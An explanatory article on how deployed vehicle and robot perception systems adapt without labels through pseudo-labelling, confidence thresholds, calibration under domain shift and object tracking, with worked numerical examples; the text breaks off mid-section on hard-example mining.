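# How deployed perception systems learn from their own confident predictions and from tracking over time

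## Why a deployed perception system needs to learn, and how it can do so without labels

A perception system is the part of a vehicle or robot that identifies surrounding objects and estimates their positions and sizes from raw sensor readings. The usual sensors are cameras and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from the reflections. The system's central component is a detector, a neural network that takes an image or a point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Before release, engineers train the detector on frames in which people have marked the correct boxes by hand. The trained network is called the source model.

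After release, the vehicle keeps recording, in places and weather that the training set may never have covered, but nobody labels the recordings. The system can still learn from them through self-training, in which it keeps the predictions that are probably right and trains on them as if a person had supplied them. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a stretch of road holds 100 cars, and a detector proposes 80 boxes, of which 72 fall on real cars. Its precision, the share of proposed boxes that are correct, is 90%. Its recall, the share of real cars that receive a box, is 72%. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing the confidence threshold, the score above which they accept a prediction. A higher threshold usually gives fewer false boxes but more missed cars. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number from 0 to 100. Engineers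 compute it by ranking all the boxes by confidence, working down the list to find the precision at each level of recall, and averaging those values. Because AP uses the scores only to rank boxes, a detector can have a high AP even if its scores are far from its real accuracy. Calibration is how well a detector's scores match that accuracy.

The standard rule for deciding whether a box "falls on" a car is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the proposed box and the true box divided by the area or volume that the two cover together. If a car is 4.5 metres long and a box of the right size sits one metre too far forward, the two boxes overlap for 3.5 metres and together cover 5.5 metres, so the IoU is about 0.64. That box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as a mistake at 0.7, so an AP figure means little without its IoU threshold.

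### A speck at 75 metres

An approaching car at 20 metres appears in a lidar scan as a dense patch of points with clear edges. At 75 metres the same car returns only about one fourteenth as many points, because a lidar spaces its beams at fixed angles and the number that land on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance. A detector may well miss the car at 75 metres and detect it a few seconds later, when it is closer. The car itself has not changed in the meantime, and most of what follows relies on that fact.

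Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as one caused by fog, night, a new city or a new sensor. It also reduces a detector's accuracy most on distant objects. *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (You, Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) tested a lidar detector trained on Argoverse, a set of recordings from American cities, on KITTI, which comes from Germany. It compared this detector with one trained on KITTI itself, scoring boxes as seen from above at an IoU of 0.5. Within 30 metres the two were about equally accurate, with an AP of 89.4 for the Argoverse detector and 90.0 for the KITTI one. The Argoverse detector scored 71.0 against 81.0 between 30 and 50 metres, and 18.0 against 40.4 between 50 and 80 metres.

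At the stricter IoU of 0.7, the imported detector did worse even within 30 metres (72.6 against 89.0), this time because it found the nearby cars but drew their boxes badly. Popular cars differ in size from place to place. When the researchers rescaled the cars in the training data to the average size in the new location and retrained, the score at close range rose to 83.8. The average size was enough to largely correct the boxes because the size error is systematic, but it didn't help the detector find distant cars, whose AP at the looser threshold fell from 18.0 to 14.6.

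Geography is only part of the cause, since the two data sets also used different sensors. In a separate test within KITTI, You and colleagues trained a detector on city and campus scenes and tested it on residential streets and open roads. It scored 36.2 at 50 to 80 metres without adaptation. The two tests used different test scenes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the change of sensor setup caused much of the drop in performance.

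*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a July 2026 survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, draws finer distinctions between these differences. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for a given input stays the same, as when a model trained in clear weather meets fog or snow. Under conditional shift, the members of a class change. Most cars in the training data were sedans, for example, but now they are trucks. Label shift changes how common each class is. Concept shift changes the right answer itself, as when road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry conditions mean "unsafe" in wet ones. Most research on adaptation during use deals only with covariate shift and assumes a fixed list of classes. A real move between countries combines several shifts, because the cars are larger and fewer as well as differently lit. Objects from classes absent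 from the training set fall outside this framework.

### Why not simply label the new data?

People label a few new conditions by hand, but this is too slow to do for every one. In *ToosiCubix* (2025), marking up one vehicle for a 3D box in a camera image took an average of 70 seconds on KITTI and 67 on Cityscapes3D, both driving data sets, though better tools could shorten that. At 70 seconds each, 10,000 vehicles would take 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and would cover only one city in one kind of weather.

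Labelling can take hours even when a model provides the first guesses. For the lidar scenes in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a pre-trained model supplied initial labels, but each annotator still spent about four hours on the first labelling of a scene and two more on refinement. These annotators labelled individual points, which is slower than drawing boxes. However, *Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026) still describes drawing 3D boxes by hand as costly, labour-intensive work that holds back the scaling of driving data.

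Most frames in a large data set can go unlabeled. The Berkeley Deep Drive collection, for example, holds 100,000 driving videos, each 40 seconds long at 30 frames a second. People annotated one frame per video, or about one in 1,200.

### The loop

Self-training uses the other 1,199. In a vehicle it runs as a loop of five steps.

1. Predict. The current model runs over unlabelled recordings and returns boxes with scores. The oncoming car gets a high score at 20 metres and a low one, or none, at 75.

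2. Select. The system accepts the predictions that are most likely to be right, in the simplest case those above a confidence threshold. Selection matters for a reason that Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, spell out: a classifier that pseudo-labels everything at once and retrains on the result ends up performing just like the one it started from.

3. Check over time. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track (a short one is a tracklet). Tracks expose isolated false alarms, fill gaps, and make hindsight labelling possible, in which later, clearer frames supply the labels for earlier ones. The box at 20 metres, carried backwards along the car's path, tells the system where the car was when it was a speck.

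4. Retrain. The model trains on the pseudo-labels, with or without the original labelled data.

5. Deploy again. The updated model replaces the old one and produces the predictions for the next round.

For the retraining step, Amini and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)\;+\;\frac{\gamma}{|X_U|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in X_U}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)\;+\;\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$$

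Here *h* is the model and ℓ measures how far its output lies from a label. The first term averages ℓ over the *m* examples in *S* that people labelled, and the second averages it over the pseudo-labelled set *X*<sub>U</sub>, where ỹ is the pseudo-label. The weight γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count, and the last term discourages overly complex models. A car that no longer has access to the original training set cannot compute the first term, and the remaining terms use no labels that a person has checked.

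One pass through this loop can improve a detector considerably. RoyChowdhury, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic adaptation of object detectors to new domains using self-training*, started with a pedestrian detector trained on clear daytime images from the Berkeley collection. They ran it on 18,000 unlabelled videos from all the other conditions, including night, rain and fog. They kept detections scoring above 0.8, used a tracker to add pedestrians the detector had missed, and discarded tracklets shorter than ten frames. Then they retrained the detector on a mixture of pseudo-labelled frames and the original labelled images. AP in the new conditions, at an IoU of 0.5, rose from 15.21 to 26.16 with confident detections alone. Adding the tracker raised it by about one point, to 27.11, so most of the gain in this experiment came from steps 1, 2 and 4. Softening the labels, so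 that less certain ones had less influence on training, brought AP to about 28.5.

### Sixty years of machines that teach themselves

The idea long predates deep learning. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown but fixed pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges to the optimal detector. When the machine's own output replaces the teacher, it no longer converges to the optimum, but "in any practical case it performs almost as well". Both findings have held up reasonably well, though a road, unlike Scudder's pattern, changes over time.

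Thirty years later, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) showed that the method worked on language. Its program learned to tell apart the senses of words like "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. Of 7,538 occurrences of "plant", 188 could be labelled at the start because the seed word "life" or "manufacturing" appeared nearby. The program learned from these which other nearby words go with each sense, labelled the occurrences it could now classify with a probability above a threshold, then retrained and repeated. Yarowsky also added a constraint from outside the classifier. A word nearly always keeps the same sense within a document, so confident classifications can overrule doubtful ones in the same document. Tracking provides a similar constraint in video, because an object recognised as a car at 20 metres was also a car when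 it was 75 metres away.

Averaged over twelve words, the program reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same algorithm trained on hand-labelled text. Its lead came from the one-sense-per-document rule, an outside constraint that the supervised version did not have. Without the rule, the self-taught program reached 94.8% from the same dictionary-based seeds. Yarowsky also noticed that the program could usually drop a wrong label when new evidence counted against it, but that some misleading clues became entrenched.

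*Semi-Supervised Self-Training of Object Detection Models* (Rosenberg, Hebert and Schneiderman, 2005) brought self-training to object detection. A small labelled set plus self-training gave results comparable to those from a much larger labelled set. Choosing the new training examples by a measure defined independently of the detector also worked far better than choosing them by the detector's own confidence, which is an early argument for step 3 of the loop.

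*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) introduced the term "pseudo-label" in its current sense. Lee's method for neural networks treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label for each unlabelled image, and recomputes it at every update. It uses no confidence threshold, but the pseudo-labels start with no weight in training and gain it slowly. On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee showed that the method is in effect equivalent to pushing the network towards more certain answers on unlabelled data, and certainty is a good guide only where the network is already mostly right. Lee's unlabelled digits came from the same collection as the labelled ones, whereas a car in its first snowstorm sees images unlike those it was trained on.

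### When the learning happens

The loop can turn at different speeds, and the speed decides what data the system may use.

| Setting | When the model changes | What it learns from | Labels for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline retraining | Between drives | Whole recordings, replayed in either direction, as often as needed | None |
| Test-time adaptation | During use | The current batch, from one new domain | None |
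| Continual test-time adaptation | During use, with no end point | Each batch once, from a changing series of domains | None |
| Ordinary continual learning | As each new task arrives | The task's full data set, often with stored examples of old tasks | Supplied by people |

Offline retraining suits a car that is parked overnight. Yurong You and colleagues propose recording the car's commute and retraining overnight so that it drives better in the morning. They assume that the car has no copy of the original training data, since manufacturers are unlikely to share it with customers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, mixed the original data into every training step.

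For continual test-time adaptation, Maharana and colleagues give a formal set-up. A source model with parameters θ<sup>S</sup> meets a sequence of unlabelled target distributions, T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>K</sub>, and nothing tells it when one gives way to the next. At each time step *t* a batch *x*<sub>t</sub> arrives, and the system updates the parameters, which start out as θ<sup>S</sup>, by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,\nabla L(x_t,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

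The system must be able to compute the loss L without labels, for example from the disagreement between its output and a pseudo-label. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. The system cannot access the original training data, and its parameters are never reset to θ<sup>S</sup>. Plain test-time adaptation uses the same kind of update but assumes a single new domain.

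Ordinary continual learning also takes tasks one after another, but people label the data for each task, and the model can usually go over it many times. Forgetting in that setting means losing earlier tasks, while in the test-time setting the main concern is losing the general competence that engineers verified before release.

Taken strictly, the formal set-up also forbids the model from revisiting past data or using future data, which rules out hindsight labelling. When the oncoming car is 75 metres away, the model doesn't yet have the clear view, and by the time the car is 20 metres away, it can no longer use the faint one. Some methods relax these rules by keeping a small memory of recent frames or a few stored source examples. A vehicle that can wait until it is parked to learn doesn't need to follow these rules at all.

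Every version of the loop risks confirmation bias and forgetting. Confirmation bias occurs when a model grows more confident in its own mistakes because it is trained on them as if they were correct. Forgetting occurs when the model loses abilities that the source model had. For example, updates made during a dark, snowy winter can worsen detection on a clear summer day.

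## Choosing which predictions to trust

The loop usually selects predictions by their confidence score. For each candidate box and class, a detector computes a logit *z*, a raw output that can take any value. A fixed function converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1. Many detectors use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which scores each class separately and turns a logit of 2 into a score of 0.88. Others use the softmax, which makes the scores of all classes add up to 1.

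### What a threshold buys

In an invented example, a detector proposes 1,000 boxes on a clear day along roads with 800 real objects. People check every box, which nobody does for a deployed system, and find that each correct box covers a different object.

| Score band | Boxes | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 192 | 96% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 250 | 140 | 56% |
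| Below 0.5 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Adding up the bands above each threshold gives the quality of the resulting pseudo-labels:

| Threshold | Pseudo-labels | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 700 | 532 | 76% | 66.5% |
| 0.7 | 450 | 392 | 87% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 192 | 96% | 24% |

A threshold of 0.9 lets in only 8 wrong labels, but it leaves 608 real objects unlabelled. The detector had proposed correct boxes for 400 of those objects, and the threshold discarded them. Discarding correct labels does more harm in detection than in image classification, where a discarded image just drops out of training. Detection training normally treats every unlabelled region of a frame as background, so a missing label teaches the detector to ignore a real object unless engineers exclude doubtful regions from the loss.

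The right threshold therefore depends on how the two kinds of error compare. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive a rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a box is real, and let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping the box has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and dropping it has an expected cost of λ*p*, so keeping is the cheaper choice when

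$$p\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

The rule was designed for boxes that a car acts on, but the same arithmetic applies to pseudo-labels. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 1/9, which means that one false label is assumed to do as much harm as nine missing ones. Probably few engineers who choose 0.9 have made that judgement. The rule also requires *p* to be a true probability, and a raw detector score often isn't one.

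### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Ŷ is the predicted class, *Y* the true one and P̂ the confidence. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

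$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. If the average scores in the four invented bands are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the gaps between acc and conf are 0.01, 0, 0.04 and 0.10. The ECE is then 0.042, which means the detector is fairly well calibrated.

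ECE is a rough measure. Its value shifts with the choice of bins, which is one reason *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, calls comparisons based on it unreliable. A model can also reach an ECE of zero by giving every prediction the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, but that score would be useless for choosing between boxes. A detector's confidence is also mixed up with how well the box fits, as *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) points out. The same scores can be well calibrated when an IoU of 0.5 counts as correct and badly overconfident at 0.7.

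Neural networks of the early 2000s were usually well calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a newer 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small older network but much too confident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence in those answers, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

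Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant *T*:

$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

Engineers fit *T* on labelled validation data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises confident errors heavily. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. In a detector with sigmoid scores, *T* = 2 turns the earlier 0.88 into 0.73. Scaling doesn't change the order of the boxes, so a threshold of 0.73 after scaling accepts the same boxes as a threshold of 0.88 before it. Temperature scaling can help engineers choose a threshold, but it can't make the scores better at separating real objects from false ones.

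### Why calibration before release does not last

Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation data and the data in use come from the same distribution. Suppose the invented detector is used in fog and again proposes 1,000 boxes, with the same number in each score band, but the shares of correct boxes are now 75%, 56%, 36% and 10%. Precision at a threshold of 0.9 falls from 96% to 75%, and the ECE rises from 0.042 to 0.22. The scores look the same as on the clear day, so a system without labels cannot detect the change from its scores alone.

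Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed the effect on real classifiers. They distorted test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. With temperature scaling, the ECE was low under weak distortion, but it rose sharply as the distortion grew.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling corrected this, cutting the ECE of one classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. Domain shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it brought the unscaled networks closer to calibration but could make the scaled ones overconfident. Under the strongest distortions, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.034. When the researchers fine-tuned such networks on skin-lesion images, calibration error again grew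 with classification error. They attribute the difference to the networks' training on vast amounts of images similar to those in the earlier tests.

Studies of other kinds of images report the same failure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean data left the ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 against 0.400. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays to another. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, because the temperatures that suited the original collection were below 1, which makes predictions more confident.

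For road scenes, Taylor and colleagues measured the effect on the threshold itself. They allowed a fixed detector to miss 20% of objects and chose the highest threshold τ that satisfied

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le 0.2$$

where R̂ is the average share of objects missed on *n* labelled calibration images. The added 1 is a safety margin: with 100 images, the measured share has to be 19.2% or less. A threshold chosen in this way on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Choosing it separately for each night-time condition brought the misses back within the budget, but at a price of 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold can rescue a detector whose scores barely separate real objects from clutter, and as pseudo-labels those boxes would be worthless. Separate thresholds also require labelled images from each condition and a way of recognising it on the road, and the weather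 estimators that the researchers tried did not isolate fog.

Recalibrating a model after release is hard because the new data has no labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that existing methods use labelled source data to approximate the new domain, and that if they overestimate accuracy there, they miss the overconfidence they are meant to fix. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature by how a prediction's confidence ranks among the others instead of by its raw value, and reports smaller errors under shift. The method assumes that the ranking stays roughly the same after the shift, which is not the case when a signpost in fog gets a higher confidence score than a pedestrian.

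Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of calibration methods in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, so a car's perception system tuned for fog may give less reliable confidence scores on a clear day.

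### High scores go to easy examples

Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, a high threshold would keep the labels that change the model least. Suppose a box has a sigmoid score *s* and the system labels it as a real object. The usual training loss is −log *s*, and its slope with respect to the logit is *s* − 1. The size of the slope is therefore 0.05 for a box that scored 0.95 and 0.45, nine times as large, for one that scored 0.55.

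The threshold also distorts the mix of examples. You and colleagues' imported detector had an AP about five times higher within 30 metres than beyond 50. Suppose a vehicle with such a detector drives past 100 near cars and 100 distant ones, and 80 of the near cars but only 10 of the distant ones clear the threshold. Near cars would supply 89% of the pseudo-labels despite making up half the traffic, and 90 distant cars would enter the training set as background. Partly hidden objects should be missed in the same way, since they also tend to score low. These effects are inferred from how detectors score objects, not measured in real pseudo-label sets.

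A single confidence threshold also favors some classes over others. If cars typically score 0.9 and cyclists 0.6, a threshold of 0.8 produces a training set with many cars and very few cyclists. Lowering the threshold for every class adds the cyclists but also many false car detections. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, notes that rare classes also receive the noisiest pseudo-labels. Only one of the several dozen methods it compares explicitly addresses calibration, although many use confidence to select labels.

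Networks still learn from high-scoring examples. A nearby car in fog may be easy to detect, but the network learns from it how fog changes edges and colours, and some of that may transfer to cars further away. RoyChowdhury and colleagues gained 11 points of AP from confident detections alone. Many methods also blur, crop or recolour the frame before training on it, which makes an easy example harder while keeping the same label.

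### Thresholds for each class and each image

One way to recover the missing cyclists is to set a separate threshold for each class. For example, a system can accept the highest-scoring fifth of the boxes it predicts for each class, whatever their actual scores. This restores some balance between classes, but the system accepts a fifth of the boxes even when all of them are wrong, as when it predicts "cyclist" boxes on a motorway without cyclists.

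Another limit of thresholds computed over a whole batch of images is that they ignore differences between the images. Snow makes pavements hard to tell from roads, while darkness makes the sky hard to tell from trees. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a threshold for each class within each image. The paper covers semantic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class instead of drawing boxes. In its procedure, ICAT, the pseudo-labels come from a teacher, which is a slowly changing copy of the model. The procedure runs as follows.

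1. The teacher predicts a class and a confidence for every pixel.

2. For each class *c*, the system sorts the confidences of the pixels with that predicted class from high to low and reads off the value φ<sub>c</sub> about a fifth of the way down.

3. It blends this value with a global threshold τ<sub>0</sub> of 0.99:

$$\tau_c=0.9\,\tau_0+0.1\,\varphi_c$$

4. Pixels that reach τ<sub>c</sub> keep the teacher's direct prediction. The others get the average of the teacher's predictions over 14 flipped and resized versions of the image.

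With these settings, the threshold can only range from 0.891 to 0.991. If the confidence a fifth of the way down a class's ranked pixels is 0.60, the threshold becomes 0.951, and more than four fifths of the pixels in that class fall back on the averaged prediction. ICAT's threshold decides which of two pseudo-labels a pixel receives, so every pixel stays in the training data, including those in hard regions.

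A second component gives difficult classes more weight by multiplying each class's loss by (1 − δ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>3</sup>, where δ<sub>c</sub> is a running average of the model's confidence in that class. A class with an average of 0.5 gets 125 times the weight of one with an average of 0.9.

Lee and colleagues took a model trained on clear daytime streets and ran it through fog, night, rain and snow three times. They scored it by mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the classes' IoU scores. The model scored 56.7 without adaptation and 58.6 with CoTTA, an influential 2022 method that uses a fixed threshold. It scored 62.4 with ICAT alone, 61.3 with the class weights alone, and 62.9 with both, so adding ICAT to the class weights raised the score by 1.6 points. The best competing method scored 62.2.

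The full method remained weak at night, where it raised the score from 40.3 to about 44 and several competitors did slightly better. When a model confidently labels the night sky "tree", those pixels pass a threshold computed from their own confidences. The results also depend on the starting value of the global setting. Values of 0.7 and 0.8 did worse than 0.99 in the first round but better in later ones. The extra views add computation to every frame, and the researchers name efficiency as a remaining problem.

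ICAT does not transfer directly to bounding boxes, because every pixel has some class, but a missed car has no box whose label a system could refine.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

A hard threshold treats scores of 0.79 and 0.81 as opposites. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DCFS*, replace the cut-off with a sliding weight. Their method gives a prediction with confidence *p* the weight

$$w(p)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(p-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if } p<\mu\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

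where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and spread of the model's confidence on recent batches. If μ is 0.70 and σ is 0.15, a prediction at 0.90 counts in full, one at 0.55 has a weight of 0.61, and one at 0.40 has a weight of 0.14. Uncertain predictions still contribute, but no single one has much influence.

The method first rescales the predicted probabilities so that every class appears equally often on average, which keeps common classes from dominating. This suits the study's test datasets, which contain equal numbers of images per class, but it would distort the labels for real road scenes, where cars far outnumber cyclists.

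On CIFAR10-C, a set of small images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, the full method cut the classification error from 43.5% to 15.5%, level with the best competitor. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the weights. Recomputing the statistics the network uses to normalise its internal signals cuts the error to 20.4% on its own. Within *DCFS*, the error fell from 28.5% to 15.5% when the researchers added the part that contains the weights, but that part also trains the model to give consistent answers on altered images. They did not compare the weights with a fixed cut-off.

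The formula also has a weakness under severe shift. Because μ follows the model's recent confidence, every prediction with above-average confidence gets full weight, even when the average is low and many of those predictions are wrong.

Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *FogTTA* that, for detectors, removing confidence-based weighting reduced accuracy slightly more than removing the threshold did. Their best threshold was 0.3, while RoyChowdhury and colleagues used 0.8 and ICAT starts from 0.99. These thresholds are of little use for other models, because each network's scores have their own scale.

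### Soft labels

A soft label changes the label itself, for example from "pedestrian" to "pedestrian, 0.7", rather than how much the label counts, as a weight does. For a sigmoid score *s* and a soft label *q*, the slope of the loss is *s* − *q*. If 70% of such boxes are pedestrians, correct hard labels would give the same slope on average. How well soft labels can replace human labels therefore depends on how well they are calibrated. In fog, where a score of 0.9 may be right only 75% of the time, soft labels push the model towards overconfidence, though less strongly than a hard label of 1 would.

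The formula also shows that a model learns nothing from its own unaltered soft output, because *s* equals *q* and the slope is zero. The label has to come from another source, such as an older copy of the model, an altered view of the frame, or a tracker. RoyChowdhury and colleagues, for example, used both detector scores and tracking for their softened labels.

### Agreement between views and models

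Comparing several predictions for the same object provides a check that a single score can't. The system can run the model on flipped or rescaled copies of a frame, or run several separately trained models, and then trust a box only where the results agree. Alternatively, it can average the results into a soft label, which moves away from 0 and 1 when they disagree.

The evidence is stronger for ensembles of separately trained models. Ovadia and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. Under strong distortion, these ensembles stayed better calibrated than temperature-scaled networks, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Single networks with twice as many filters did not show this benefit, so it did not come from size alone. Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that ensembles improve calibration on both familiar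 and shifted data. They found that calibrating each model before averaging works better under shift than calibrating the average. Adding unrelated images to the calibration set was not worthwhile for ensembles, though it was for single models.

This takes five times the computation, which a parked car can supply more easily than a moving one. Using flipped and rescaled views requires only one set of weights, but because the predictions all come from the same model, they share more of its errors.

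Shared errors limit every version of this method. If five models each made mistakes independently on 20% of boxes, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of them. But models trained on the same clear-weather frames tend to fail on the same foggy ones, and their agreement then makes a wrong label look reliable. A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window can score highly in all five models and all fourteen views because they all use the same frame.

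## Using tracking and motion prediction to find the detector's mistakes

Real objects persist and move smoothly, so neighbouring frames provide evidence that a single frame can't. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves only 5 centimetres between frames. If a detector detects a pedestrian in frames 1 and 3 but not in frame 2, it probably missed the pedestrian in frame 2. A detection in frame 2 alone is probably false.

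These two conclusions are not equally safe. Suppose a detector finds a certain pedestrian in 90% of frames and mistakes a certain lamp post for a pedestrian in 2% of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The probabilities of the two patterns are then:

| Three frames in a row | Pedestrian | Lamp post |
|---|---|---|
| Found, missed, found | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0004 |
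| Missed, found, missed | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.019 |

The pedestrian is about 200 times as likely as the lamp post to produce a gap between two detections, but the lamp post is only about twice as likely as the pedestrian to produce a lone detection. The odds also depend on how common each is on the street. With ten such lamp posts for every pedestrian, the odds are about 21 to 1 that a gap comes from a pedestrian, and about 21 to 1 that a lone detection comes from a lamp post.

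Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector tends to repeat its mistakes. A shop-window reflection that stays in view for three seconds can produce 90 detections in a row, and this method cannot distinguish them from detections of a real person.

### Linking detections into tracks

To find gaps and lone detections, a system must match the boxes that belong to the same object across frames. *COVTrack++* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes tracking-by-detection as the dominant approach. It repeats four steps for every frame.

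1. Predict. The tracker estimates where each object it is following should now be, from the object's last position and velocity.

2. Match. It compares the predicted boxes with the new detections, usually by IoU, and pairs them up so that each track gets at most one detection and each detection at most one track.

3. Update. It corrects each matched track's position and velocity using the new detection.

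4. Start and end. An unmatched detection starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms after a few more matches. A track that goes unmatched for too long ends.

Pairing the best overlaps first can produce wrong matches in a crowd. Suppose track A has an IoU of 0.60 with detection 1 and 0.50 with detection 2, while track B has 0.55 with detection 1 and 0.10 with detection 2. Taking the highest value first pairs A with 1 and leaves B with 2, for a total of 0.70. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.05 and is more likely to be right. Trackers therefore maximise the total, which the Hungarian algorithm does without trying every combination. Many also compare what the objects look like, because overlap fails when an object moves further than its own width between frames.

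The limits in step 4 depend on the frame rate. A rule that drops tracks shorter than ten frames requires a third of a second of evidence at 30 frames a second, but only a twentieth of a second at 200. *FATE* (Bhuian and Kang, 2026) works at such rates using event cameras, which report brightness changes at each pixel as they happen instead of taking whole pictures. People have typically labelled only about 20 moments in each second of event data. *FATE* therefore links a detector's outputs into tracks to create labels for the moments in between, and the detector retrained on these labels works at up to 200 Hz.

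### One step of a Kalman filter

Many trackers predict positions with a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and velocity, along with the variance (the squared typical error) of each. When a new measurement arrives, the filter combines it with the prediction, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

Take the oncoming car and a lidar that scans ten times a second. The filter currently places the car at a distance of 40.0 metres with a velocity of −15 m/s, negative because the distance is shrinking. The variances are 0.25 for position and 4 for velocity, so the typical errors are 0.5 metres and 2 m/s, and in this example they start out uncorrelated. For the next scan, 0.1 seconds later, the filter predicts

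$$p^-=40.0+(-15)(0.1)=38.5$$

$$P^-=0.25+(0.1)^2\times 4+0.01=0.30$$

The variance grows because the velocity is uncertain and because the car may brake or speed up, for which the filter adds 0.01. (A full filter adds some uncertainty to the velocity too.) Now the detector places the car at 38.0 metres, with a measurement variance of 0.20. The Kalman gain *K* sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection:

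$$K=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20}=0.6$$

$$p=38.5+0.6\,(38.0-38.5)=38.2$$

$$P=(1-0.6)\times 0.30=0.12$$

The new estimate lies between the prediction and the detection and is more certain than either. The filter also corrects the velocity, since a car that is closer than predicted is probably approaching faster. The covariance between the position and velocity errors is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Dividing it by 0.50 gives a gain of 0.8, so the velocity changes by 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4 m/s, to −15.4 m/s.

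If the detector misses the car, the filter keeps its prediction of 38.5 metres, and the system can use a box at that position as a pseudo-label. The label becomes less accurate as the gap in detections grows. After three missed scans, the typical error is 0.8 metres, which still gives an IoU of 0.70 if the box is displaced along the length of a 4.5-metre car. After ten missed scans, or one second, the typical error is 2.1 metres and the IoU is 0.36. The predicted box can then fall below even the lenient threshold of 0.5, which is why trackers end a track after a limited gap.

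### Two kinds of training example

Misses and lone detections make good training examples because they show where the detector fails. P-N learning, a method from 2010, used the paths of objects in video to correct a classifier's labels. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural detectors of faces and pedestrians.

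One method looked for false alarms by taking every detection that scored above 0.8 and searching up to five frames on each side for the patch that looked most like it. If no detection in those frames overlapped the matching patch with an IoU of at least 0.2, the method counted the original detection as isolated. To find misses, it looked for single frames without a detection in the middle of an otherwise continuous track.

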